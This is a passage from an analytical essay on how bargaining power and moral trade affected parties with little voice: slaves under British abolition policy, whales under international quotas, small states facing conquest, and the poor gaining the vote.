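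Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that there was no such decline before 1807. Kaufmann and Pape use his figures and describe the decline thesis as discredited. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent between 1803 and 1807, and British ships were carrying just over half of all the slaves transported, so it is hard to see the ban as a way of leaving a failing business. The evidence is less clear for the emancipation of colonial slaves in 1833, because British sugar had lost ground by then, partly because of the earlier ban. Economic interests could have made that decision easier without being the reason for it.

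Planters had one selfish reason to support the patrols, which was to deny new slaves to their foreign competitors. But the planters had little political influence left by the late 1830s, when the patrols expanded.

#### Revolts

Enslaved people had more power than the creatures in Hume's thought experiment. They could run away, burn a plantation or attack a crew. Historians commonly estimate that captives rebelled on about one slaving voyage in ten, and shipowners paid for extra sailors and weapons to guard against revolts. In the example of the hundred units, such resistance means the strong party can no longer take everything without waste. But the slavers spent the money on restraining captives instead of treating them better.

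A large revolt could do more. The revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 led to Haiti's independence and took a major importer out of the trade. Forty years later, enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters, whose militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. Reports of the violence disgusted many people in Britain and strengthened the case for emancipation. In 1832 the abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton warned Parliament of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. Kaufmann and Pape mention revolts only in passing, but Williams gave them more weight, arguing that by 1833 the slaves would have freed themselves if Parliament had not freed them.

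Revolt did not always help. A bloody uprising in Cuba in 1844 led to harsh repression and a law forbidding officials to search plantations for people slavers had landed illegally. Unlike the Jamaican rebels, whose sympathisers in Britain could outvote the planters, the Cuban rebels had no comparable allies in Havana or Madrid.

### Paying people to do what they don't believe in

The £400,000 payment was possible because British campaigners thought the slave trade a terrible wrong and the Spanish government minded it much less. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as any trade that depends on a difference in the parties' moral views.

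Ord's main example is about two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and somewhat about poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor, thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a larger moral gain. The animals and the poor also benefit, though they took no part in the agreement and had nothing to offer. Ord uses the term *mixed* moral trade for exchanges like the one with Spain, in which one side gets money and the other a moral gain.

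Trades like these are hard to enforce. Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, and that he wouldn't have given up meat without the deal. Ord suggests that the parties can check on each other and end the deal if either cheats, or put down deposits that a cheat would lose. Britain's payment to Spain had neither safeguard. Once Spain had the money, it had little financial reason to enforce the ban, and the courts and naval searches were an attempt to provide one. The prospect of payment also gives a government that is already thinking of ending a harmful practice a reason to wait for an offer.

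Governments and charities still make similar purchases. Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* gives the example of Conservation International, which in 1987 bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc also surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and found that large majorities were open to moral trades, even over abortion. People with stronger views were less willing, and their main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word.

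A moral trade starts from what would happen without a deal, which favours whoever is doing the harm. The £20 million that Parliament voted in 1833 went to slave owners. Many abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. The freed people got no money and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", for up to seven years under the original plan. The planters' lobby had fewer than twenty firm supporters in the Commons by then. But upper-class members still dominated Parliament and, as Kaufmann and Pape explain, did not want to set a precedent against any private property.

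### How power sets the terms

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) makes the role of power explicit. In its example, one movement wants to preserve nature as it is, and another wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side values complete control at 100, so if they fight for it with equal chances of winning, fighting is worth 50 to each on average. But the first movement cares most about large animals and species diversity, so the second could eliminate mainly the animals that the first would miss least. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at 60, which makes it better for both than fighting.

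The terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the animals' supporters had only a 10 per cent chance, fighting would be worth 10 to them, so they would have reason to accept any deal worth slightly more. Tomasik finds this regrettable but sees no way to avoid it. Like caged hens, the animals count only through their supporters, and which of them get relief depends on what the other side is willing to give up. A large animal that nature lovers admire could be among the last to benefit, however much it suffers.

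An invented example shows the same thing for captives. Suppose a country ships 10,000 people a year. Its slavers' profit on each varies evenly from nothing, on the worst voyages, to £20 on the best. Advocates in another country would pay up to a certain amount for each person spared. That amount reflects both how much money they have and how much they care, so doubling either one doubles it. The two countries do best by cancelling every voyage that earns less per captive than the advocates would pay, and Nash's rule splits the gain equally:

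| Advocates would pay, per captive | Captives spared | Slavers' lost profit | Payment | Gain to each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| £4 | 2,000 | £4,000 | £6,000 | £2,000 |
| £8 | 4,000 | £16,000 | £24,000 | £8,000 |
| £20 | 10,000 | £100,000 | £150,000 | £50,000 |

In the second row, sparing 2,000 people is worth £8,000 to the advocates and costs the slavers £4,000. The payment is £6,000, halfway between the two. Doubling the advocates' concern or wealth doubles the number of captives spared, until the trade ends.

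The deal also protects the people whose exploitation is least profitable. In 1815, for example, Portugal promised to give up the slave trade north of the equator but kept the more valuable trade from Angola to Brazil.

Naval power can partly substitute for money. If patrols reduced the profit on every captive by £5, slavers would abandon the voyages that became unprofitable, sparing 2,500 people without any payment. Advocates willing to pay £4 per person could then buy the freedom of another 2,000.

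#### Threats

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, ask whether people with different values could reach a very good long-term future by trading with one another. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill explains that they think such a future is very unlikely unless people try hard to bring it about. But deliberate effort can make a rare outcome common. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of aircraft, which are common because engineers aimed at flight, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a minority who want to do good might similarly achieve a great deal by trading with people who want other things. They also warn that threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains.

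Caring about someone gives others a way to put pressure on you. Captains at Old Calabar relied on this when they accepted a merchant's relative as a pawn, because the relative was good security only if the merchant wanted him back.

In the invented example, suppose the advocates would pay £4 to spare each captive. The slaving country now threatens to ship 3,000 extra people, at a loss of £1 each, unless it gets a better price. Carrying out the threat would cost it £3,000, but the advocates would count it as a £12,000 loss. Under Nash's rule, the payment for the original deal rises from £6,000 to £10,500. The deal still spares 2,000 captives, but that is worth only £8,000 to the advocates, so they would have been better off if the slavers had never found out that they cared.

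The captives can lose as well. If the advocates refuse to pay and the slaving country carries out its threat, it ships 3,000 more people than it would have if nobody had cared about them. If this happens more than two times in five, captives do worse on average than they would with no advocates. Advocates can discourage such threats by refusing to pay to stop any voyage that the slavers would not otherwise have made. But slavers who doubt the advocates' resolve may send the ships anyway, and the captives aboard would suffer even if the advocates held firm.

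## Whaling agreements before and after the moratorium

Britain ended much of the slave trade by pressing other countries to give it up. Whales eventually gained powerful advocates too, but only after the whaling countries had spent half a century making agreements about how many to kill. Those countries had set up the International Whaling Commission to manage their industry, but by 1982 most of its members had no whaling fleets, and that year it voted to stop commercial whaling.

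Whales could influence neither kind of agreement. They have nothing to trade, they can't punish a fleet, and they can rarely escape a modern catcher boat. They become harder to hunt only when they become scarce, which helps only the survivors. Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014) estimate in *Emptying the oceans* that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999. Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist* reports that these included nearly a million fin whales, 560,000 sperm whales and 379,000 blue whales.

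### A quota based on oil

The early limits on Antarctic whaling were meant to raise the price of whale oil, which manufacturers used in soap and margarine. In the 1930/31 season, whalers killed more than 40,000 whales there and produced 3.6 million barrels of oil, far more than they could sell at a good price. The fisheries scientist Sidney Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, describes how the companies, mostly Norwegian and British, then agreed to produce less. Output stayed about a third below the peak until 1937, when German and Japanese fleets began large-scale whaling. Cooperation among whalers therefore spared some whales while the companies wanted less oil.

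The companies needed a way to count whales of different sizes, so they invented the Blue Whale Unit. One unit was one blue whale, or the number of smaller whales that gave roughly as much oil: two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

In 1946, fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which aimed to conserve whales so that future generations of people would have a supply of them. Its preamble, reproduced in whaling.jp's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), refers to safeguarding whale stocks for future generations. The official text in the American Statutes at Large (1946) gives the purpose as conserving the stocks to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry".

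The Commission that the convention created took over the Blue Whale Unit and began with an Antarctic limit of 16,000 units a season. The scientists who proposed this figure didn't know how many whales there were. At the wartime conference that first adopted the limit, the Americans had suggested 15,000 and the British 20,000. The Norwegian delegate later admitted that 16,000 was slightly too high.

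### How the unit failed each species

A fleet could fill its share of the limit with any mixture of the four species. Twelve units could be 12 blue whales, 24 fin whales or 72 sei whales. Blue whales were the best target because one yielded as much oil as two fin whales and took only one successful chase. Companies also paid gunners larger bonuses for larger whales, and the largest were often pregnant blue whales.

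Hunters usually give up on a rare animal when finding it takes too long, but these fleets kept killing blue whales because they also hunted the more common fin whales. Income from fin whales covered the voyage, so a gunner who came across one of the last blue whales could kill it at little extra cost. As blue and humpback whales declined, the fleets relied on fin whales, then sei whales, and after 1972 mainly the much smaller minke whales. The Commission's scientists wanted a separate limit for each species, but discussion of the idea began only in 1956, and Norway and the Netherlands opposed it. The Commission agreed in 1971 to drop the blue whale unit.

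The International Whaling Commission was slow to reduce its total catch limit. In 1954 its scientific subcommittee recommended a cut from 15,500 blue whale units to 14,500, and the members refused to cut even 500. They did not lower the limit to 4,500 units until the 1965/66 season.

Whaling countries had two reasons to resist a lower limit. The convention prohibited the Commission from dividing the total catch into national quotas, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the season closed. Members could also exempt themselves from a new rule by objecting within 90 days, or leave the convention altogether. Norway and the Netherlands left for a few years during a dispute over how to share the catch, which countries were negotiating outside the Commission. At one point the talks stalled because the Dutch wanted a bonus of 90 units and the other countries had offered 80.

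Each country used its bargaining power to win concessions from the others, and these came out of the whale stocks.

### The Soviet catches

The limits would have protected whales poorly even if everyone had kept to them, and the Soviet Union did not. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, used formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers to reconstruct what its fleets had done. They estimate that Soviet whalers killed about 534,000 whales and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports to the Commission. These are some of the figures for the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986:

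| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |

Two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand soon closed for lack of whales. No one had been allowed to hunt right whales since the 1930s.

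The whalers were trying to meet production targets that planners in Moscow set without regard to how many whales were left. The planners often raised the next year's target to whatever a fleet had just achieved. Crews that met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and most workers who fell short were easy to replace. Scientists on one fleet warned in 1962 that three humpback stocks were almost completely wiped out.

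Other countries suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Soviet ships turned up in the wrong places and seasons, and their catch figures looked so odd that a committee of independent scientists, which included Holt, ignored most of the figures. Norwegian whalers discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960. But nobody made a formal accusation at the Commission, partly for fear that the Soviet Union would walk out. Unlike Greif's merchants, who could easily replace a cheat, the whaling countries could not replace the Soviet Union, whose fleets would have gone on whaling outside the agreement.

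In 1954 Norway suggested putting international observers on ships, but the Commission didn't do so until 1972. Large-scale Soviet violations then stopped, but the Soviet Union and Japan supplied observers for each other's fleets. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that some illegal catches continued with the knowledge of Japanese observers, while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan.

### When a single owner would hunt a species to extinction

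Much of this looks like a failure of cooperation. But a single company that owned every whale in the Antarctic might also have wiped them out, even with no rivals to race and nobody to deceive. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) showed that an owner may make the most money by killing every whale if the stock grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 whales. The stock grows by 4 per cent a year, and each whale caught brings a profit of £1,000. The owner can kill the 400 whales added each year and earn £400,000 a year for ever. Or he can kill all 10,000 now and invest the £10 million. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the investment pays £1 million a year. At 2 per cent, it pays only £200,000, so he would do better to keep the whales.

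Letting the stock grow first would not help the owner at the higher rate. After ten years without hunting, the owner would have about 14,800 whales worth £14.8 million, while the £10 million would have grown to almost £26 million. The same reasoning applies to the last few whales, as long as each is still worth £1,000 and the remaining stock grows by no more than 4 per cent a year.

Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, notes that Clark's result requires the price to stay above the cost of a catch even as the stock shrinks to nothing. Scarce whales usually take longer to find, and if the cost of catching one had risen to its sale price by the time only 1,000 were left, the owner would stop there. Sinn thinks costs are likely to rise steeply for animals scattered across the ocean but may stay low for animals that gather in groups. An owner who expected the price of whale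 products to rise would also have more reason to wait.

High hunting costs don't always save a species, because a small population may be unable to recover. If a species needs 1,500 whales to sustain itself and hunting is profitable until only 1,000 are left, it will die out even if nobody hunts the last ones. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that extinction can be the most profitable plan at any interest rate if the species has such a minimum and the initial stock is small enough.

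The interest rate needed to make extinction the most profitable outcome also depends on the cost of catching whales. If that cost does not rise as whales become scarce, a rate above the stock's fastest growth rate is enough. If it does rise, but even the last whale is worth catching, extinction is certain in Clark's model when the rate is more than twice the fastest growth rate. The example's interest rate of 10 per cent is high enough in both cases, since it is more than twice the growth rate of 4 per cent.

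*The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, a review of Clark's work, points out that many economists had recommended private ownership as the cure for overfishing. Ownership removes the race to catch whales before others do, and so would a perfectly enforced agreement among whaling countries. In both cases, though, whalers would still compare the return from conserving whales with the return from other investments. In 1942 the chairman of Salvesen, the main British whaling company, urged his government to abandon the pre-war agreements. He expected only Britain and Norway to go whaling after the war, and he wanted to produce as much oil as possible in the first season or two and think about conservation later.

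A patient owner would preserve the species but keep killing individual whales. In the example, he kills 400 a year, so after 25 years he has killed as many as the impatient owner did at once, and he continues indefinitely. If the convention had achieved its aim of a lasting industry, the result would have been the same.

### The vote to stop

Any country could join the Commission, and many countries without a whaling industry joined during the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1982 the members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. A binding decision needed three quarters of the votes cast for or against, so the proposal would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it.

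A government with no whalers lost almost nothing by voting for the moratorium, much less than Britain had given up for abolition. Even slight concern for whales could therefore be enough to decide its vote, as with a vote on sharing in Vanderschraaf's imagined community.

Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union wanted to continue whaling after the vote, so they lodged objections, as the convention allowed. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* reports that Japan killed 5,519 whales in the 1985/86 season under its objection, which it withdrew after the United States threatened to bar its boats from American fishing grounds. Britain had used a moral trade to get Spain's promise on the slave trade, but the Americans relied on a threat, as campaigners for caged hens do, and it helped the whales because Japan wanted American fish.

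Japan then used another exception in the convention, which lets any member issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research. It killed 17,637 whales this way between 1987 and 2019, and the meat went on sale. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under the convention. The Commission also allows some indigenous communities to hunt whales for their own needs.

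Norway still hunts commercially under its objection. The Soviet Union never withdrew its objection but stopped whaling in 1987, when it had one ageing fleet left. In 2018 a majority of the Commission declared that its purpose included protecting whales permanently. Japan responded by leaving in 2019 and resuming commercial whaling in its own waters. But it also gave up its Antarctic hunt, so whales there were safer after it left. In recent years Norwegian whalers have killed roughly 400 to 600 minke whales a year, and Japanese whalers about 300 whales of several species.

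### Recovery

The moratorium did more for the species that fleets were still hunting legally in 1982, especially minke, sperm and Bryde's whales, than for humpback and blue whales. The Commission had banned the hunting of humpbacks throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1963 and protected Antarctic blue whales soon after, and the large illegal catches ended when observers arrived in 1972. The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), which campaigns against whaling, credits the moratorium with saving several species from extinction and letting some populations recover, but this gives it too much credit for humpback and blue whales.

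Recovery has been uneven. The humpbacks that breed off Brazil had fallen to a few hundred in the 1950s but numbered about 25,000 by 2019, close to their original population. Humpbacks around the Pacific islands have recovered more slowly. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite an estimate of only 30 right whales in the eastern North Pacific. The Antarctic once had about 250,000 blue whales. In 1989 the Commission's scientists put the number at 453, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survival Questioned*. Later surveys found more, but still only a few thousand.

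### Conscience or a dying industry

The industry's decline made the moratorium much easier to pass, because any country that quit whaling might then vote against it. Whalers had killed most of the large whales, and vegetable oils could replace whale oil in food and soap. The price of whale oil fell from £85 a ton in the mid-1960s to £49 in 1968, which Holt gives as one reason Norway left the Antarctic. Britain and the Netherlands had already sold their fleets. Southern Fried Science's *The evolution of the International Whaling Commission* links the Commission's turn towards conservation to the collapse of commercial whaling.

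Decline doesn't fully explain the moratorium, though. Prices had recovered by the 1970s. Whale oil reached a record $550 a ton in 1974, and sperm oil, which had sold for £60 in 1967, reached $850 in 1977. Japan still valued whaling enough to object to the moratorium and then use the research exception for decades. Countries concerned only with the long-term supply of whale products would probably have set low limits for the depleted species and kept hunting the more numerous minke whales. A zero limit for every species makes more sense if many governments distrusted any quota, as the Commission's record gave them reason to do, or if their voters thought killing whales was wrong. Holt describes a slow but steady growth in the belief that commercial whaling is inhumane and meets no human need.

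Both causes probably mattered, with moral concern creating much of the demand for a ban and the industry's decline making agreement easier. The moratorium doesn't apply to Norway, where the government has subsidised whaling and sets its own quota. Yet whalers there regularly catch fewer minke whales than the quota allows because demand is weak, and this now protects more of Norway's minke whales than the Commission does.

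## Great powers, small states and the widening of the vote

Unlike whales in the talks about how many of them to kill, the people of Melos, a small island in the Aegean, could argue for themselves. In 416 BC Athens, the strongest naval power in Greece, sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to make the island join its empire. Thucydides sets out each side's arguments in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, though he probably composed much of the wording himself.

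The Athenians would not discuss justice, which they thought applied only between parties with equal power to compel each other. They offered to let the Melians keep their property if Melos became an ally and paid tribute. They said both sides would gain, since the Melians would live and Athens would have a working city to tax. The Melians asked to stay neutral instead, and argued that this was in Athens's interest. They said that an attack would turn other neutral cities against Athens, and that Sparta, Athens's main enemy, had founded Melos and would defend it. They added that Athens might need fair treatment itself if its empire ever fell. The Athenians answered that their subjects would take Melian neutrality as a sign of weakness, that Sparta would not cross a sea Athens controlled, and that they accepted the risk of their empire falling.

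The Melians refused the terms, and Sparta did not come to help. When the city surrendered that winter, the Athenians killed the men of military age, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 settlers. Athens lost the war twelve years later. The historian Xenophon records that the Athenians then expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, and that some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta spared it. The Melians were right that Athens might one day need mercy, but in 416 BC that danger seemed too distant to affect the Athenians' decision.

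### The Berlin Conference

In November 1884, delegates from fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and new territorial claims in Africa. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had invited Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden-Norway, the Ottoman Empire and the United States. Nobody represented the peoples of the Congo Basin, the region the delegates discussed most.

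The powers drew most of Africa's borders after the Berlin Conference, in treaties between two or three of them at a time, although the conference is often said to have divided the continent. The General Act, which they signed in February 1885, mainly set rules to prevent conflict among them. It opened the Congo Basin to merchants of every nation and the Congo and Niger rivers to their ships. A power that claimed a new stretch of coast had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. A power with territory in the Congo Basin could declare it neutral if war broke out in Europe, and signatories that quarrelled over the basin had to try mediation before they fought.

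In Article 6 the powers also promised to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", improve their moral and material well-being and help suppress slavery. But the act gave Africans no court to complain to and no say in whether a power had kept its word. Unlike a breach of the trade rules, which would injure other signatories, a breach of Article 6 would injure only people who had not signed.

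Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, reports that European states never conquered territory from each other's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914, though they had often done so in the eighteenth century and still fought wars of conquest within Europe. Goettlich attributes this mainly to a shared belief that law governed relations among "civilised" nations and did not protect anyone else.

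Britain applied both standards in the Sudan in 1898. It claimed the territory by right of conquest after its forces slaughtered the Mahdist state's army. When the British commander, Herbert Kitchener, then found a small French expedition at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, he offered its leader a whisky and soda. Britain was ready to fight if the French stayed, and the French withdrew. But both governments argued at length that they had not trespassed on the other's land. Neither thought it could openly claim the other's territory by conquest, as Britain had just claimed the territory of the Mahdists.

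This restraint was an achievement of cooperation, and it probably made conquering Africa cheaper, because empires that trusted each other's borders could spend less on defending them. Even in 1914, a Kenyan newspaper called for the British and German settlers of East Africa to remain neutral and "carry the white man's burden" together. Goettlich notes that both colonies had faced African uprisings in 1905, so their small European populations had a common interest in not fighting each other. The colonial powers had a rule like one in Vanderschraaf's game, where members can stay on good terms with one another while agreeing that giving nothing to outsiders is no offence.

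#### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium had asked for the conference, and the other powers recognised a state in the Congo that belonged to him personally. He claimed all land that his officials considered vacant, along with its rubber and ivory, and made villagers collect both. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, burned villages that fell short, and cut off the hands of the dead to prove they had not wasted bullets. Nobody took a census, and estimates of the death toll, which includes many deaths from disease and hunger, run from about one million to more than ten million.

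The Congolese had labour that Leopold badly wanted, but his soldiers could take it by force. Many people fought back or fled. But France soon gave similar concessions to companies in its own part of the Congo, so crossing the border was a poor alternative. A second international agreement, the Brussels Act of 1890, committed its signatories, including the Congo Free State, to ending the slave trade in Africa and restricted the sale of firearms there. The act may have helped against slave traders, but it also made armed resistance harder.

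The promise in Article 6 eventually helped, because advocates in Europe could hold governments to it. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships brought rubber from the Congo and took back mostly guns and ammunition, which suggested that nobody was paying for the rubber. In 1903 the House of Commons asked the British government to raise the matter with the other powers that had signed the Berlin act. Merchants whom Leopold had shut out also supported the campaign, since his monopoly broke the act's promise of free trade. Belgium took the colony from him in 1908, more than twenty years after the act was signed. The worst violence declined, but forced labour continued.

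### Why most small states have survived since 1945

Many weak states outside Africa also disappeared before the Second World War. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to a finding by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal cited in the introduction to her E-International Relations *Interview*. After the war, the violent takeover of whole states became rare. In *State Death*, Fazal gives much of the credit to a rule against conquest backed by the United States.

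*The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher 2001) traces how this rule spread from the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 to the United Nations Charter of 1945, which forbids the use of force against the territory or independence of any state. Zacher found that coercive changes to borders had declined markedly over the previous half-century. By his count, about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with territory changing hands, compared with 30 per cent afterwards. Several things could have caused this decline.

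#### Rivalry among the strong

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals, are particularly likely to die. A buffer might expect each rival to protect it from the other, as the Melians expected help from Sparta. But each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain land and a better position from which to attack. Both might prefer to leave it alone, but neither can make a promise that the other trusts. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which moving first brings a lasting advantage, and the buffer can do little to punish the rival that moves.

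Some buffer states survive because an invader's rival makes a credible threat of war. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, and Britain, which had promised to defend Afghanistan, came close to war. Afghanistan kept its independence, although Britain controlled its foreign relations. But Goettlich describes how the two empires settled the border between themselves, with Russia keeping Panjdeh and giving up other land in exchange.

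Rival powers are more useful to a small state when it can turn from one to the other, as many small states did during the Cold War, or when its protector is far away and doesn't want its land. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi forces out. Kuwait's oil gave the coalition a reason to fight that it might not have had for a poorer country.

#### The falling value of conquest

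Conquest may also have become less worthwhile. In an economy that depends on skills and trade, an invader can seize factories, but skilled workers may leave or refuse to work. Trade also gives powerful countries access to foreign goods without the expense of governing the countries that produce them. Goettlich points out that British politicians understood this in the 1820s, when the foreign secretary, George Canning, expected newly independent Latin America to be "English" in practice if Britain managed its own affairs well.

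Some evidence counts against this explanation. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1998) that invaders could extract a great deal from industrial societies, as Germany did from occupied western Europe. Oil and minerals are still worth stealing. Several Pacific island states have no army but hold rights over enormous fishing grounds, so a strong neighbour could profit from taking them. Low profits alone don't explain why no neighbour has done so.

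Many conquests were not made for profit. According to New Books Network's summary of Dan Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026), the motives are often national image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. A fall in the economic value of land would do little to discourage conquests made for these reasons.

#### A rule that also protects the strong

Strong states favor a rule against taking territory because they have territory too, and because it stops their rivals from growing. Small states therefore belong to the same protected class as the powerful, as whales and the Congolese did not. If governments ignored the conquest of a weak state, they would weaken a rule they might later need themselves. The Melians made the same argument, but Athens at the time belonged to no general agreement against conquest that its victims could invoke.

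After 1945, former colonies became independent states. Most African governments accepted the borders that empires had drawn, because each could lose land if its neighbours disputed them. Europeans had agreed on these borders to avoid fighting each other, but the borders later protected some of the peoples they had conquered.

Scholars dispute how much the rule against conquest itself restrains anyone. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states had declined, but that attempts to take parts of them were far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Modern challengers typically seize a small area quickly and then try to avoid a war, and they increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. Altman concludes that governments are avoiding actions likely to start wars, and that better data undermine most of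 the evidence for the rule's influence.

If he is right, a small state's safety depends on whether invading it would start a war that the invader fears. Its own army may be too weak to pose that threat, so it needs other states to be willing to fight or impose sanctions. The rule can still help those states agree on when to act. This makes the rule's effect hard to separate from that of fear of war, because the rule may be part of the reason the invader is afraid.

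In *How States Die* (2025), Douglas Lemke counts any organised group that controls a populated territory as a state, whether or not it is a recognised country. His chapter *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) covers only the developing world, where he finds that death became less likely after 1945 for unrecognised territories but not for sovereign states. A rule protecting recognised states should have had the opposite effect. Lemke's wider definition of state death, which includes Somalia's collapse in 1991, may account for part of the difference, since a ban on conquest can't stop a government from collapsing. But his result is a reason not to assume that the rule protected poor countries as well as it protected rich ones.

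Fazal's essay *The Return of Conquest?*, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, called the war the most threatening test of the rule against conquest since 1945. Goettlich recounts that the American president has since threatened to take over Greenland, Canada, Gaza and the Panama Canal. These threats matter a great deal if Fazal is right that American support made the rule effective. She warned that a shift in American power or preferences could make violent state death common again. Enforcement also depends on who breaks the rule. Noema's *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion* argues that Western governments have overlooked or supported expansion by Israel and Rwanda.

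Altman's evidence covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024. On his account, small seizures are nothing new, so another one wouldn't show that the restraint has collapsed. The successful takeover of a whole recognised state would be much stronger evidence. Goettlich expects governments to change how they apply the rule before they abandon it. They have already done this by treating invasion and annexation differently, as the United States did when it overthrew Iraq's government in 2003 without claiming any Iraqi land.

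The rule protects borders, but people can still suffer badly inside them. Recognition of the Congo Free State, for example, secured Leopold's claim against other empires without making the Congolese any safer from him.

### Why elites gave up their monopoly on the vote

While the delegates were meeting in Berlin, Parliament passed a reform act that roughly doubled the number of men who could vote in Britain. It was the third large extension of the vote in the nineteenth century, after those of 1832 and 1867. Poorer voters were likely to want higher taxes on the rich, so it is puzzling that a parliament of rich men gave them the vote.

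Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elite extended the vote because it feared a revolution and the poor would not have believed a lesser promise. The poor can threaten revolt only in some years, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can offer them money in those years, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger passes, and the poor know this. The vote lets the poor set taxes in the quiet years as well.

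This example uses the model's equations. Four fifths of the people are poor and earn 5 a year each, and the rest earn 30, so the average income is 10. The government can collect at most 40 per cent in tax, because above that people would switch to work it can't tax. It shares the revenue equally. At that rate a poor person pays 2, receives 4 and ends up with 7, while a rich person ends up with 22. A revolution would destroy 52 per cent of the economy and leave the rich with nothing, while each poor person would get 6 a year from then on.

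If the poor had the vote they would choose the highest tax and get 7 every year, which is better than revolting. If the elite keeps power and pays the same amount only in threatening years, the poor get 7 in those years and 5 in the others. Let q be the chance that any given year is threatening and δ the discount factor. Counting from a threatening year, this is worth the same to a poor person as a steady yearly income of

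7 − 2δ(1 − q)

With δ at 0.9, this is at least 6 only if q is 0.44 or more. The results for different values of q are:

| Years in which the poor can revolt | What the elite does | Yearly value to a poor person |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays nothing | 5 |
| One in twenty | Extends the vote at the first threat | 5 before the threat, 7 after |
| Three in five | Pays in threatening years | 6 |
| All | Pays every year | 6 |

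People who can revolt one year in twenty end up with more than those who can revolt every year. When the threat is permanent, people can believe the elite's promise to keep paying them, so the elite need only pay enough to prevent a revolution. The elite has to give up control when the threat is rare, because people wouldn't believe it would keep paying once the threat had passed.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest workers' movement in Europe, got welfare programmes long before full democracy. Bismarck introduced sickness and accident insurance for workers in 1883 and 1884, just before the conference promised to look after the well-being of Africans. Unlike the Africans, the workers could threaten his government if it stopped paying.

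#### Evidence and objections

In Britain, riots and protests came before the reforms of 1832 and 1867. Crowds broke into Hyde Park in July 1866, and the next year Parliament raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. In Sweden, full democracy followed the unrest of 1918, when revolutions in Russia and Germany had alarmed the upper classes. The gains also look substantial. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900.

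Changes that follow an extension of the vote are not necessarily caused by it. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (2013), Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues compared many countries and found that democracy raised tax revenue but had no consistent effect on inequality.

A more direct criticism concerns the elite's intentions. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who told Parliament in 1831 that his reform was meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. This criticism weakens one of their best-known examples but does not cover the later British reforms or the other countries. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, doubts that rulers usually choose democracy. He argues that they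 more often lose power through their own errors while trying to keep it.

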